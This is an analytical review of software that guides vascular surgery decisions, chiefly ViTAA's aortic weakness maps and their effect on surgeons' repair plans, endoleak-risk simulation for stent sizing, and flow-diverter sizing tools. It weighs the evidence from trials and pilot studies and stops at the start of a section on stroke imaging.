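Surgeons usually monitor an abdominal aortic aneurysm until it reaches 5.5 cm, but a few aneurysms rupture before then. Software from ViTAA Medical, a Montreal company, estimates where an aneurysm's wall is weak, whatever its diameter, and produces what the company calls Regional Aortic Weakness (RAW) Maps. *A Multicenter Case Review Program* (Lumsden, Bilodeau and colleagues, 2026) tested how the maps affected surgeons' plans for five patients, most of whose aneurysms were below the usual threshold for repair. After seeing the maps, the surgeons recommended repair much more often. We can't tell from the published totals whether they also agreed with each other more often, and the study did not test whether the extra repairs would have helped anyone.

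### How the software produces a weakness score

A standard CT angiogram, an X-ray scan taken after an injection of dye, shows the aorta as a still image. A gated scan uses a recording of the heartbeat to sort the images by timing, so it shows the aorta at several points in each beat. The aortic wall stretches slightly with every pulse, and a weak area may stretch more than its surroundings.

Forneris, Kennard and colleagues (2021), in *Linking Aortic Mechanical Properties, Gene Expression and Microstructure*, set out a method for turning a gated scan into a score. They traced the blood channel and the outer wall of each patient's aorta, and divided the wall into 24 patches. For each patch they calculated three quantities:

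- Strain is how much the wall stretches during a heartbeat. Software followed points on the outer wall from image to image and calculated the stretch, which averaged about 3%.
- Thrombus thickness is the depth of the clot that lines many aneurysms. It averaged 4.6 mm. Lumsden and colleagues cite evidence linking this clot to low oxygen and inflammation in the wall.
- Wall shear stress is the friction of flowing blood against the wall. It isn't visible on a scan, so the researchers simulated the blood flow on a computer. Earlier studies had linked low shear stress to clot formation, growth and rupture.

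The strain calculation uses the patient's own images and needs no assumption about how stiff the wall is. The flow simulation is less specific to the patient because it treats the wall as rigid, takes the incoming flow from earlier research and assumes that half of the blood goes down each leg.

The researchers then ranked the patches on each quantity and split them into four equal groups, numbered 1 to 4 from the lowest values to the highest. The formula reverses the numbers for shear stress, because low values are the worrying ones:

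RAW = 10 × [thrombus group + strain group + (5 − shear group) − 3] / 9

A patch with clot in the thickest group (4), strain in the third group (3) and shear stress in the lowest group (1) scores 10 × (4 + 3 + 4 − 3) / 9, or about 8.9 on a scale from 0 to 10. A quarter of the patches always fall in the top group for strain, even if every aneurysm is stable. A high score therefore means that a patch compares badly with other patches, and it does not give the probability of rupture.

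The surgeons in the 2026 study used a proprietary version that colours the whole wall and gives scores from 1 to 10. Lumsden and colleagues state that the score is neither a direct measurement of wall strength nor a standalone measure of rupture risk. They also do not specify a score at which surgeons should operate. Two surgeons who see a 7 could reasonably draw opposite conclusions, which limits how far the maps could standardise decisions.

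Sources differ on whether the maps count as AI. Lumsden and colleagues call the software an image-analysis platform, and the 2021 formula involves no machine learning. But Randy Moore (2024), ViTAA's co-founder and chief medical officer, describes the analysis as AI-based in his conference slides, *Computer Analysis Of CT Factors Determining Wall Weakness In AAAs*. Medical Device Network's *FDA clears ViTAA Medical AI aortic surgery planning tool* also reports that AiORTA Maps, the product that generates the score, applies AI to CT scans.

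More detail is available about a sister product, AiORTA Plan, which measures aneurysms before surgery. Its AI traces the aorta on the scan, and the software then calculates diameters and lengths from the traced shape, according to a summary released by the US medical device regulator, the FDA (2026). The maps may also use AI to trace the aorta. The FDA has cleared AiORTA Plan as a measurement tool that is not intended to suggest treatment. AiORTA Maps was still in clinical studies when the company announced the first clearance, according to Vascular Specialist's *ViTAA Medical announces FDA 510(k) clearance for aortic planning platform*.

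### How the maps changed surgeons' plans

Fifteen North American vascular surgeons reviewed anonymous first and follow-up scans of five patients from one hospital in Alberta. For each scan, the surgeons looked at static CT images, measured the aneurysm with their usual software and recorded a plan. They then read the RAW report and stated what, if anything, they would change. The plans did not affect the patients' care.

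| | Repair in the standard plan | Repair after the map | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) | Plans changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First scan | 12 of 75 (16.0%) | 20 of 74 (27.0%) | 1.69 (1.09 to 2.63) | 18.9% |
| Follow-up scan | 17 of 75 (22.7%) | 32 of 75 (42.7%) | 1.88 (1.30 to 2.72) | 28.0% |

The relative risk is the second rate divided by the first, so Lumsden and colleagues describe the surgeons as 69% and 88% more likely to recommend surgery. In absolute terms, the repair rate rose by 11 percentage points at the first scan and by 20 at follow-up.

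Much of the increase was in EVAR, which surgeons chose 72% more often at the first scan (P = 0.065) and 57% more often at follow-up (P = 0.057). Both P values are just above the usual cut-off for statistical significance, 0.05. Surgeons also chose more fenestrated EVAR, in which the stent graft has holes for the arteries to the kidneys and other organs, so it can seal higher up the aorta. Its share rose from 2.7% to 6.8% at the first scan (P = 0.25) and from 7% to 11% at follow-up (P = 0.38). Each of these increases is only about three extra recommendations, so chance could easily explain them.

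Some surgeons moved away from repair. If "changed" means switching between repair and no repair, the totals imply that 11 plans switched to repair and three switched away from it at the first scan, compared with 18 and three at follow-up.

Most plans began as waiting, so many more could switch to repair than away from it, which makes these counts look lopsided. At the first scan, surgeons switched 11 of 62 waiting plans (18%) to repair and three of 12 repair plans (25%) to waiting. On those figures, a waiting plan was no more likely to change than a repair plan. Switching both kinds of plan at the same rate would still have raised the repair rate, which started at 16%. At follow-up, surgeons switched 18 of 58 waiting plans (31%) to repair and three of 17 repair plans (18%) to waiting. That looks more like a real push towards surgery, although the second percentage is based on very few plans.

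### Whether the surgeons agreed more

Pairwise agreement is the chance that two of the surgeons made the same choice for the same patient. Calculating it requires the number of surgeons who chose repair for each patient, but Lumsden and colleagues report only totals across all five surgeons. Many different sets of votes could produce those totals.

At follow-up, the surgeons' standard plans included 17 recommendations for repair. Agreement would be lowest, at 0.63, if these were spread evenly, with four for each of two patients and three for each of the others. It would be highest, at 0.95, if all 15 surgeons had recommended repair for one patient and two had recommended it for another. After the surgeons saw the maps, they made 32 recommendations for repair, so agreement could be anywhere from 0.48 to 0.95.

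The number of changed plans narrows the possibilities a little, but not enough to settle the question. Both invented sets of votes below match the published totals of 18 switches towards repair and three away, with at least one switch for every patient.

| | Surgeons choosing repair for each patient, before the map | After the map | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeons converge | 7, 7, 1, 1, 1 | 15, 15, 2, 0, 0 | 0.71, rising to 0.95 |
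| Surgeons diverge | 15, 2, 0, 0, 0 | 13, 5, 5, 5, 4 | 0.95, falling to 0.58 |

The maps nearly eliminate disagreement in the first version and create a lot of it in the second. The study is therefore good evidence that these surgeons' decisions shifted, but it is not evidence that they became more or less consistent. Publishing the votes for each patient before and after surgeons saw the map, at both scans, would show which happened and would take only 20 numbers.

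Small groups of surgeons later discussed one patient each. One group would have continued medical treatment for a 70-year-old man with a 4.6 cm aneurysm with or without the map. Another said the maps made them more likely to operate early on a 79-year-old. Three surgeons reviewed an 84-year-old, and before seeing the map two preferred to wait and one preferred open repair. Afterwards the third also chose to wait, so the group agreed more and favoured surgery less. These discussions are weak evidence because each involved only a few surgeons and one patient.

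According to the notes on the 84-year-old, surgeons using three different programs measured the diameter of his aneurysm at anywhere from 39 to 51 mm. Few surgeons would consider operating at 39 mm, but 51 mm is close to the threshold, so some disagreement about treatment may come from the measurements. A tool that gave every surgeon the same accurate diameter, as AiORTA Plan is meant to, might make decisions more consistent without any estimate of wall strength, though the study did not test this.

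### Other possible reasons for the shift

The surgeons rightly recorded their standard plans first, but every surgeon then saw a map. The study had no comparison group that reconsidered its plans with no new information, or with a sham map of meaningless colours, so it cannot separate the effect of the maps from the effect of reconsidering. Lumsden and colleagues acknowledge that the review order may have introduced bias.

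The form may also have encouraged changes. It carried over the surgeon's standard plan and included a question about what the surgeon would change based on the ViTAA data. A surgeon who has just studied a new kind of map may feel that "none" is an unhelpful answer. And if surgeons finished a patient's first scan before opening the follow-up scan, they had already seen one map when they made the second standard plan.

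The ViTAA plans also drew on gated scans, which show the wall moving, while the standard plans used static images. The study therefore cannot separate the effect of the score from that of the extra imaging. Many patients under surveillance have ultrasound, which involves no radiation, so using the maps routinely would mean more CT scans for them.

Surgeons also received a manual, study guides, videos and live remote training in how to use the software, which may have taught them to take high scores seriously. When they rated which of ViTAA's measurements had influenced them, diameter came out at only 5.3%, far behind the RAW score and its location. They had already measured the diameter before they opened the report, so the low figure does not mean they had stopped caring about size.

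ViTAA sponsored the study, with a research grant from W. L. Gore & Associates, which makes stent grafts. Denis Bilodeau, ViTAA's vice-president of clinical operations and a shareholder, and Alan Lumsden, a consultant on its scientific advisory board, designed the study, interpreted the results and wrote the paper. Vascular News' *Is an aortic aneurysm in the mail?* reported that Lumsden also hosted ViTAA's symposium at a 2025 surgical conference. An independent team might have chosen different patients or included a control group, though these ties don't make the counts wrong.

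Five patients is also a very small sample. The statistical method allowed for the tendency of judgements of the same patient to resemble each other, but with so few patients such methods often make results look more certain than they are. The surgeons were all North American. Pouncey and colleagues found that North American surgeons offered repair more often than British surgeons did, so a British panel might have reacted differently to the same maps.

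### What trials found about early repair

More repairs would be a good result if the patients needed them. The five patient histories that Lumsden and colleagues summarise show how hard that is to judge.

| Patient | Diameter | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Man, 70, with lung and heart disease | 4.6 cm, later 5.8 cm | Put off repair, then had semi-urgent EVAR three years after the first scan; died of lung cancer three years later |
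| Man, 79, with lung disease | 4.7 cm, rising to 5.2 cm | Open repair in 2020; died of lung disease in 2024 |
| Man, 64, with severe high blood pressure | 5.2 cm | EVAR in 2019; the aneurysm has shrunk |
| Man, 84, weighing 40 kg | 5.2 cm | Endovascular repair; the aneurysm has shrunk, with a very small endoleak |
| Woman, 73, with an ulcer in the aortic wall | 4.1 cm, rising to 4.8 cm | Open repair, followed by massive bleeding; died of sepsis 30 days later |

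None of the histories mentions a rupture. The first man waited and later had a successful repair, while the woman died after an operation on an aneurysm below even the 5 cm threshold that many surgeons use for women. These outcomes do not show that waiting is safer, because all five patients eventually had surgery and the researchers chose them from an existing database. But an early operation can kill someone whose aneurysm might not have ruptured.

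Four randomised trials provide much better evidence, because they assigned patients with small aneurysms to early repair or to surveillance. The UK Small Aneurysm Trial (UKSAT) and the ADAM trial of American veterans tested open surgery, while CAESAR and PIVOTAL tested EVAR.

| Trial | Patients | Diameter | Deaths from any cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| UKSAT | 1,090 | 4.0 to 5.5 cm | No significant difference over six years |
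| ADAM | 1,136 | 4.0 to 5.4 cm | 25.1% with early repair, 21.5% with surveillance, after about five years on average |
| CAESAR | 360 | 4.1 to 5.4 cm | 14.5% with early repair, 10.1% with surveillance, at four and a half years |
| PIVOTAL | 728 | 4.0 to 5.0 cm | 4.1% in each group, after 20 months on average |

The differences in ADAM and CAESAR could be due to chance, so these trials do not show that early repair is harmful. In UKSAT, a small advantage for early surgery appeared after eight years but had gone by 12 years. The researchers suspected that the advantage was partly because more patients in the early-surgery group had given up smoking.

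Early surgery did not help because small aneurysms under surveillance seldom ruptured. About 1% a year ruptured in UKSAT and 0.6% in ADAM, while 5.8% of the early-surgery patients in UKSAT died within 30 days of their operation. About three in five of the patients under surveillance in both trials eventually had a repair. Early repair therefore mostly meant operating sooner on many patients who would have had surgery anyway, and operating on others who would have died of something else first.

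The trials are not conclusive. Far fewer patients now die after EVAR than died after open surgery in UKSAT. The two EVAR trials were smaller and shorter, and PIVOTAL recorded only 15 deaths in each group. Nearly all of the ADAM patients were men, so the trial provides little evidence about women, whose aneurysms rupture at smaller diameters. Waiting can also rule out EVAR, since CAESAR's researchers estimated that one in six patients under surveillance might become unsuitable for it within three years.

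The strongest argument for a tool like ViTAA's is that the trials measured averages. If a few small aneurysms have dangerously weak walls, repairing those early could save lives even though repairing all small aneurysms does not. Moore argues this from experience. In Vascular News' *New analysis brings aneurysm rupture prediction closer, but more data needed*, he recalls a patient with a small aneurysm who died on his operating table after Moore had followed the guidelines.

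Moore also says that up to 12% of patients may have a rupture below the size threshold. Lumsden and colleagues use 12% as a rupture rate, writing that aneurysms under 5 cm can rupture "at rates as high as 12%". Small aneurysms can account for 12% of ruptures even if very few of them rupture. Suppose that in one year, 12 of 2,000 people with small aneurysms have a rupture, as do 88 of 1,000 people with large ones. Small aneurysms then account for 12% of the 100 ruptures, but a person with one has only a 0.6% chance of a rupture that year. A 12% share of ruptures is therefore compatible with the trials. A 12% rupture rate would be far above the yearly rates they recorded, unless it covers many years or an unusually high-risk group.

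### Evidence that the score predicts rupture

The maps can justify early repair only if high scores identify the aneurysms that would otherwise rupture. Forneris and colleagues provide some evidence that the scores reflect real weakness. They calculated scores for 22 patients before surgery and tested pieces of aortic wall from nine of them. Mechanically weaker samples had significantly higher scores (P = 0.035), as did samples with little elastin, a protein that lets the wall recoil (P = 0.020). The testers did not know the scores, which strengthens the result. ViTAA Medical's *Revolutionary vascular health assessment* describes this as validation in 22 patients, but the tissue came from only nine. The study also did not test whether weak patches went on to rupture.

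The score may change even if the wall does not. The 64-year-old's scores improved after he started taking blood pressure medicine, and Lumsden and colleagues attribute the improvement to reduced strain. Lower pressure stretches the same wall less, so his aorta may have been under less load without being stronger. The lower load could still reduce the risk of rupture, but it makes a falling score hard to interpret. The surgeons who discussed his case said the improvement left them less certain about when and how to repair the aneurysm.

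*AI-powered assessment of biomarkers for growth prediction of abdominal aortic aneurysms* (Forneris, Beddoes and colleagues, 2023), a later study, used an AI model to relate the same three measurements to local growth in 36 patients. Moore's slides give an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.93 for predicting growth at one year. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen case with the outcome than to one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Growth matters because it leads to repair and tends to precede rupture, but surveillance already detects it. A prediction would add most to surveillance if it identified aneurysms that rupture before the next scan.

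ViTAA's most direct test compared 38 ruptured aneurysms with 38 intact ones of similar size, in patients of similar age. A traditional calculation of wall stress did not distinguish the two groups (P = 0.3). According to Moore, ViTAA's analysis correctly classified every ruptured aneurysm and 83% of the intact ones, for an overall accuracy of 92%. Rao Vallabhaneni, a surgeon at the University of Liverpool, objected that aneurysm tissue varies so much within and between patients that this sample was too small to develop a reliable tool. Moore replied that the results were the proof, but agreed that more data were essential.

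The reported specificity of 83% cannot be a simple count over all 38 intact aneurysms, because clearing 31 would give 82% and clearing 32 would give 84%. The percentages could be averages over several tests, or they could come from a smaller test group, such as six ruptured and six intact aneurysms with one false alarm. If the test group was that small, the perfect sensitivity is much weaker evidence than it seems.

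Even if the software is as accurate as reported, most of its alarms among people with small aneurysms would be false, because so few of those aneurysms rupture. Suppose 10 of 1,000 patients would have a rupture within a year. The software would flag all 10, along with about 168 of the other 990, so only about one in 18 flagged patients would have a rupture that year.

That might still be accurate enough to justify early repair. If surgeons operated on all 178 flagged patients, five or six would die in hospital at the 3.1% death rate for planned open repair in the UK registry, and probably fewer than one at the 0.3% rate for EVAR. Ten ruptures would probably kill more people than either type of repair, even without counting ruptures in later years. But if the software caught only seven of the 10 ruptures and raised false alarms for 40% of everyone else, surgeons would operate on about 400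 people. With open surgery, about 12 would die in hospital, more than the seven ruptures prevented that year. The case for early repair therefore depends on accuracy figures that ViTAA has not yet established in patients with small aneurysms.

All three studies involved Moore, so none is independent validation. The claims also vary with the audience. On its web page *Personalized aortic care*, ViTAA Medical presents the index as able to find areas of potential rapid growth and so serve as a surrogate for rupture. Lumsden and colleagues are more careful, stating that their findings do not establish better risk assessment, more appropriate treatment or better outcomes. Yet in the same paper they write that the score "has been validated to identify areas of aortic wall weakness", and they treat the woman's fragile tissue and fatal bleeding as an illustration of its value.

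*ViTAA Registry Pre- and Post-Operative Monitoring for Endovascular Aortic Aneurysm Repair* describes ViTAA Medical's ongoing prospective observational study of 200 participants, which began in December 2021. The study could show whether high scores precede growth, but it is probably too small to provide much evidence about rupture. Even if all 200 participants were under surveillance, a rupture rate of 1% a year would mean about two ruptures annually, and some participants are having EVAR instead.

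A better test would randomise patients with small aneurysms and high scores to early repair or continued surveillance. Lee, Jones and colleagues (2017) considered a similar trial in *Data for the Oxford Abdominal Aortic Aneurysm Study international survey*. They described a hypothetical patient with a 4 cm aneurysm that a new biomarker predicted would grow fast, and asked vascular professionals whether they would refer patients to a trial comparing early and late surgery.

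### Other tools for predicting rupture

ViTAA has competitors that use different information. *Individual risk assessment for rupture of abdominal aortic aneurysm using artificial intelligence* (Skovbo and colleagues, 2025) describes SHAPFire, a machine-learning model that combines many small decision trees. The researchers developed it from the records of 637 patients at two Danish hospitals, 213 of whom had ruptured aneurysms. Of 68 possible predictors, the model kept 20, and ranked aneurysm size, blood pressure and the relationship between height and weight highest. In the half of the patients set aside for testing, its AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.74 for diameter alone (P = 0.008).

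SHAPFire's evidence base is larger than ViTAA's, but it doesn't answer the question about small aneurysms either. The comparison group had all had planned surgery, and most of them would have reached the usual threshold. A model can learn to tell these patients from people with ruptures without learning which small aneurysms are safe to leave. About a third of the patients in the study had ruptures, so the model's estimates would also need adjusting before a doctor could tell a patient their actual risk. Skovbo and colleagues say the tool needs testing at other hospitals before doctors use it.

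*Machine Learning Models Used to Predict Abdominal Aortic Aneurysm Growth and Rupture* (2026), a systematic review, found promising results on the data used to develop the models, but few tests on outside data. It rated 61% of the studies as having a low risk of bias, but often raised doubts about whether their results applied to ordinary patients. The review called for prospective studies of how such models affect decisions.

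Better prediction could lead to fewer operations as well as more. *Merging Geometrical, Biomechanical, and Clinical Data To Assess the Rupture Risk*, by Alloisio, Siika and colleagues, describes the diameter threshold as "very conservative decision making", and an accurate model might identify large aneurysms that surgeons could safely leave alone. ViTAA's study had little chance of detecting this benefit, because surgeons already planned to wait in about four-fifths of its assessments.

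SHAPFire also prompted an exchange of letters about how much influence such tools should have. According to Vascular News' *Vascular surgery meets AI*, Antonio Sterpetti and colleagues at Sapienza University in Rome wrote that AI recommendations should "remain simple suggestions" and could not replace surgeons' opinions in complex cases. They were worried about legal disputes and about the dignity of patients and surgeons. Skovbo and colleagues replied that AI should support clinical expertise, not replace it. The two sides hardly disagree, but a tool can change how many people have surgery even when the surgeon stays in charge. In ViTAA's study, surgeons' recommendations for repair at follow-up rose from 17 to 32, even though they made every decision themselves and no score obliged them to operate.

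## Simulation software and the choice of device

ViTAA's maps affected whether surgeons wanted to operate. Other software helps surgeons who have mostly settled on a stent graft or similar device choose its size, by predicting how a particular device will sit in a particular patient's artery. Unlike a prediction of rupture, this prediction can be partly checked on a scan after the operation.

### How the Endoleak Risk Index works

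A stent graft has to be somewhat wider than the aortic neck so that it presses against the wall and seals. If it is too narrow, an endoleak can form at its upper end (type 1a), and the aneurysm then stays under pressure and can still rupture. If the graft is much too wide, its edge can fold inwards. *Early clinical experiences with AI-based EVAR planning using the Endoleak Risk Index* (Keschenau, Döring and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 24% of patients have a type 1a endoleak within six years of planned EVAR.

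Surgeons usually measure the neck at several levels on a CT scan and look up the graft size in the manufacturer's chart. A neck that widens or tapers can match two or three sizes. Surgeons can also get different measurements of the same neck. *Endograft Sizing for Endovascular Aortic Repair and Incidence of Endoleak Type 1A* (Buijs, Zeebregts and colleagues, 2016) found that differences between observers could skew the measured diameter by 14%. For a 25 mm neck that is 3.5 mm, enough to change the graft size.

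The Endoleak Risk Index, from the French company PrediSurge, tests a planned graft on a computer first. It has European certification for one product, Medtronic's Endurant graft, and works in four steps:

1. The software builds a three-dimensional model of the patient's aorta from the CT scan and gives the wall realistic mechanical properties. PrediSurge calls this a digital twin.
2. It builds a similar model of the graft in the size the surgeon has in mind.
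3. It simulates the graft opening inside the aorta, by dividing both into small elements and calculating how each one deforms.
4. It calculates about 50 indicators at the upper seal, such as gaps between graft and wall, how round the graft is and how much wider it is than the neck. A machine-learning model combines them into one result, elevated or low risk, with a confidence level.

In the published results, every size with a probability above 0.5 counts as elevated. The surgeon can repeat the simulation with a larger or smaller graft and compare.

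### The Giessen pilot

Keschenau and colleagues first tried the index on ten patients who had received Endurant grafts at University Hospital Giessen in Germany at least three years earlier. It flagged six patients; four of them had leaks, and none of the other four patients did. This fits the manufacturer's figures of 96% sensitivity and 78% specificity, but with only four leaks the true sensitivity could be as low as about 40%.

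Even if the manufacturer's figures are right, many warnings will be false. If 24 of 100 patients developed a leak within six years, the software would have flagged 23 of them and about 17 of the other 76, so roughly four in ten warnings would be false.

The team then used the index for ten new patients between March 2024 and March 2025. The operating surgeon planned the graft as usual, looked at the simulation and made a final decision after a team discussion. The software flagged the planned size in five patients, according to the paper's patient-by-patient table. The patient counts in the abstract differ from those in the table, but the table matches the paper's discussion section.

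| Patient | Risk with the planned graft | Risk with another size | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High (no figure) | Not simulated | A different surgeon, who had not seen the result, implanted the same size from another manufacturer |
| 2 | 0.72 (36 mm) | 0.73 (32 mm) | Plan kept, but the patient died of a heart problem before the operation |
| 6 | 0.93 (32 mm) | 0.91 (36 mm), 0.93 (28 mm) | Team ordered a custom-made fenestrated graft |
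| 9 | 0.90 (32 mm) | 0.76 (36 mm) | Plan kept, 32 mm graft implanted |
| 10 | 0.88 (32 mm) | 0.66 (36 mm) | Team implanted the 36 mm graft |

Two plans therefore changed and three stayed the same. In the other five patients the software rated the planned size as low risk, and the surgeons kept it.

A switch rate of two in five would be misleading, because patient 1's surgeon never saw the warning. Patient 2 died before anyone could learn whether the graft would have sealed. Patient 9 is the only one whose team considered a warning and then implanted the planned graft.

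That decision could have been sound judgement, since false alarms are common, or under-reliance, if the graft later leaks. Or the team may have had no better option, because the larger graft was flagged too. The remaining choices were a fenestrated graft, small anchors to pin the graft to the wall, or open surgery, and an older patient might reasonably prefer some risk of a leak to any of them. Patient 9's one month of follow-up is too short to settle the matter, since two of the four leaks among the earlier patients appeared only after 64 and 79 months.

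The changed plans are also hard to judge. For Patient 10, the manufacturer's chart recommended a 32 mm graft, but the team used a different one to reduce the predicted risk. The simulation showed that the new graft had better contact with the wall but might fold near the top, and the software still rated it as elevated risk, at above 50%. Patient 6 was the only one whose planned graft fell outside the manufacturer's instructions for use. A colleague checking those instructions might have raised the same objection without a simulation.

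None of the new patients had a type 1a endoleak during a median follow-up of three months, which is reassuring about immediate failures but provides little evidence about the index. The study also had no comparison group whose plans got an extra team discussion without the software, and Keschenau and colleagues suggest studying this. Two of them are consultants for PrediSurge and Medtronic, and another co-founded PrediSurge.

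The pilot did not measure whether surgeons agreed more, because the team recorded one joint plan for each patient and gave most weight to the views of its most experienced members. Patient 8's case still shows how the software might help. A junior colleague had measured the neck differently and proposed a smaller graft than the senior surgeons wanted. The software rated the smaller graft as elevated risk (0.83) and the larger one as low risk (0.32), and the team kept the larger one.

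In *Digital Twin and Artificial Intelligence Technologies to Assess the Type IA Endoleak*, Cho, Kim and Joh (2025), a group in Seoul, tested a different score with the same name. They combined three measurements from a simulated deployment and counted scores above 0.80 as positive. The score was positive in all five patients who had a leak and in three of the ten who did not, but the researchers apparently chose the cut-off using the same 15 patients.

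They also report a sensitivity of only 8.3% for conventional planning, which looks like a mix-up. Of their 45 comparison patients, 24 had difficult necks and two had leaks. The 8.3% matches two out of 24, the share of patients with difficult necks who had leaks. Sensitivity is the share of patients with leaks who had difficult necks, which seems to be two out of two on the same counts. *Artificial Intelligence in 3D Aortic CTA Segmentation for Abdominal Aortic Aneurysm Management* (2026), a narrative review, rightly calls such models a proof of concept.

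### Choosing flow diverters for brain aneurysms

Better evidence on agreement comes from brain aneurysms. A flow diverter is a fine mesh tube that a doctor places in the artery across the mouth of an aneurysm, so that most of the blood flows past the aneurysm. The doctor must choose the tube's diameter and length. *Multimodal Deep Learning and Knowledge‐Enhanced Intelligent Decision Support System* (Wen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces NeurAneuNet, software that measures the artery on a three-dimensional scan and lists the three tube sizes it ranks highest, each with a confidence score.

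Six physicians chose flow diverter sizes for 21 aneurysms that had already received one. Each physician judged every case both with and without the software, in random order and at least two weeks apart. Three senior specialists had agreed on the best device size for each aneurysm, and the last two columns show how often the physicians chose it.

| Physicians | Average time alone | Average time with software | Best size chosen alone | Best size chosen with software |
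|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two senior | 435 s | 361 s | 42 of 42 | 42 of 42 |
| Two intermediate | 647 s | 372 s | 34 of 42 | 40 of 42 |
| Two junior | 933 s | 381 s | 29 of 42 | 39 of 42 |
| All six | 672 s | 371 s | 105 of 126 (83%) | 121 of 126 (96%) |

With the software, the standard deviation of planning time fell from 225 to 51 seconds. Average planning time also fell, but by less, so the standard deviation dropped from 33% to 14% of the average. Junior physicians took over eight minutes longer than senior ones without the software and 20 seconds longer with it.

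Wen and colleagues do not report how often the physicians agreed with each other, but the possible range can be calculated from their totals. Without the software, the six physicians made 21 choices that differed from the reference. Pairwise agreement would be lowest, at 67%, if each of these choices was for a different aneurysm. It would be highest, at 83%, if they involved as few aneurysms as possible and the physicians who were wrong about an aneurysm all chose the same wrong size. With the software, only five choices differed from the reference, so agreement must have been between 92% and 96%. The two ranges don't overlap, so agreement must have risen. The same kind of calculation could not show whether agreement rose with ViTAA's weakness maps.

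Whether the choices also got better depends on the reference used to judge them. The three specialists set it after the procedures by assessing how well each device fitted, not simply by adopting the software's answers. But they could see only the device that the patient had received. If it fitted well, they would probably have called it the best size even if a neighbouring size would have worked equally well.

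The software was trained on sizes chosen by surgeons at another hospital in the same Chinese military system. If surgeons at the two hospitals share habits, the software and the specialists will tend to agree for that reason alone. Wen and colleagues also don't say whether the two senior participants, who matched the reference every time, belonged to the panel that set it. The study is good evidence that the software helps junior physicians choose as their senior colleagues would. It did not measure complications or whether the aneurysms closed.

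The study also can't show how the physicians handled bad advice, because the software's first choice differed from the reference only once, when it suggested a diameter of 4.25 mm instead of 4.0 mm. Both senior physicians must have rejected that suggestion, since they made no errors. The other four made five errors, two by the intermediate physicians and three by the juniors. Those totals are possible whether all four followed the wrong suggestion or none did. Wen and colleagues propose expert review whenever the software's confidence is below 85%. That rule would have caught this case, where confidence was 81.5%, but they set it after seeing the results.

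Simulation can also shift the average choice. A flow diverter's final length is hard to guess because the mesh stretches as it narrows. In *Virtual implantation of Derivo Embolization Devices using PreSize Neurovascular software* (Ngo, Flottmann and colleagues, 2023), the devices ended up on average 25% longer than their labelled length. Two specialists in Hamburg used the PreSize simulation to choose devices for 98 aneurysms that colleagues had already treated, and each chose devices about 4 mm shorter on average than those implanted.

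Shorter devices cover fewer bends and side branches, so choosing them may be an improvement. But nobody implanted the shorter devices, and a doctor may choose a closer fit on a screen than in a patient, where a device that is too short can cause a clot. The two specialists' average lengths were nearly identical, but they may still have chosen different devices for individual patients. One accepted the software's automatic suggestion in 78% of cases and the other in 65%. PreSize's manufacturer, Oxford Heartbeat, took part in the study.

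### Shared measurement errors

Sizing a device is easier to standardise than the decision to operate because it depends mostly on geometry. Two surgeons who agree on the diameter of the aneurysm's neck and use the same chart have only one or two sizes to choose from. Whether to operate also depends on how long the patient is likely to live, how they feel about surgery and a risk of rupture that nobody can measure directly. Giving both surgeons the same measurements therefore removes much of their disagreement about size but little of their disagreement about whether to operate. The two decisions are no longer separate when every size looks unsafe, as happened with patient 6, because the team then has to reconsider the whole operation.

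Software does not yet measure everything well enough to serve as a standard. In *Introduction and validation of OSCAR*, Wegner, Buhné and colleagues (2026) tested an algorithm that suggests stent sizes for narrowed pelvic arteries, for which they say no accepted sizing guideline exists. Four radiologists' diameters differed from each other by 7% on average, and the algorithm's differed from theirs by 13%. If all doctors adopted the algorithm's diameters, they would agree with each other, but their choices would be further from the radiologists' than the radiologists' were from one another. For length, the algorithm differed from the radiologists by 33%, slightly less than the 40% by which they differed among themselves. It also failed to detect any narrowing in 15% of patients.

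Software can make doctors' measurements more consistent but less accurate. Before replacing an aortic valve through a catheter, doctors measure the ring in which the new valve will sit, because a valve that is too small can leak or move. Massie, Parent and colleagues (2023), in *Automated and semi-automated 3D echocardiographic software for aortic annulus sizing*, had experts and a novice measure the ring on ultrasound images of 89 patients, with CT as the reference. When they measured by hand, the novice's circumferences were on average 1.5 mm smaller than the experts'. With fully automatic software, the gap fell to 0.2 mm, and individual differences varied less too. But the automatic circumferences were about 6% smaller than on CT for both the experts and the novice, compared with 1% for experts measuring by hand. The software tended to draw the border too far inside the ring, possibly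 because calcium blurred the edge.

Common ways of testing software can miss an error that shifts every measurement in the same direction. Abara, Mustapha and colleagues (2025), in *The Operative Role of Artificial Intelligence in Vascular Surgery*, describe a French study in which software traced aneurysms in 90 seconds, compared with 35 minutes by hand, and the two sets of results had a correlation above 0.90. Correlation measures whether larger aneurysms get larger values, so it would be just as high if the software made every diameter 4 mm too small. Dinc and Ardic (2025), in *AI-driven decision making for intravascular device selection in aortic disease*, argue that AI tools reduce variability in device planning. This is plausible, but tools that reduce variability could still make this kind of error.

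Errors also differ between products. *Automated CMR Quantification of Pulmonary Artery Size-Based and Slow-Flow Metrics* (2026), a study of MRI scans, found that automated diameters of the aorta and the main lung artery were about 4 mm below routine clinical measurements, while the CT software in *AortaExplorer* (2026) slightly overestimated aortic diameters. Measurements that are accurate on average can still be less accurate for particular patients. *Evaluation of clinical performance of artificial intelligence-assisted measurement of thoracic aortic diameter* (2026) found that AI-assisted measurements were about as accurate as manual ones overall but slightly worse in patients with a torn aortic wall (an average error of 1.3 mm against 1.0 mm).

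Hospitals that buy different software could therefore develop new differences between them, even as surgeons within each hospital agree more. The effect could also extend from device size to the decision to repair. If a program measured abdominal aneurysms 4 mm too small, a 57 mm aneurysm would appear as 53 mm, below the usual threshold for repair, and a second surgeon using the same program would get the same measurement.

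## Stroke imaging software and the decision to remove a clot

Stroke software checks whether a large artery in the brain is blocked, which is a simpler task than that of aneurysm software. It often helps doctors find more blockages, and in England more patients had clots removed in hospitals that adopted it. There is much less evidence that it helps specialists agree on which patients to treat once they know an artery is blocked.

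### Clots, treatments and scans

In an ischaemic stroke, a clot cuts off the blood supply to part of the brain. A large vessel occlusion is a clot in one of the main arteries, usually the last part of the internal carotid or the first part of the middle cerebral artery. According to the protocol by Diestro and colleagues, 70% to 90% of patients with a large vessel occlusion cannot live independently afterwards if they receive only the best medical treatment.

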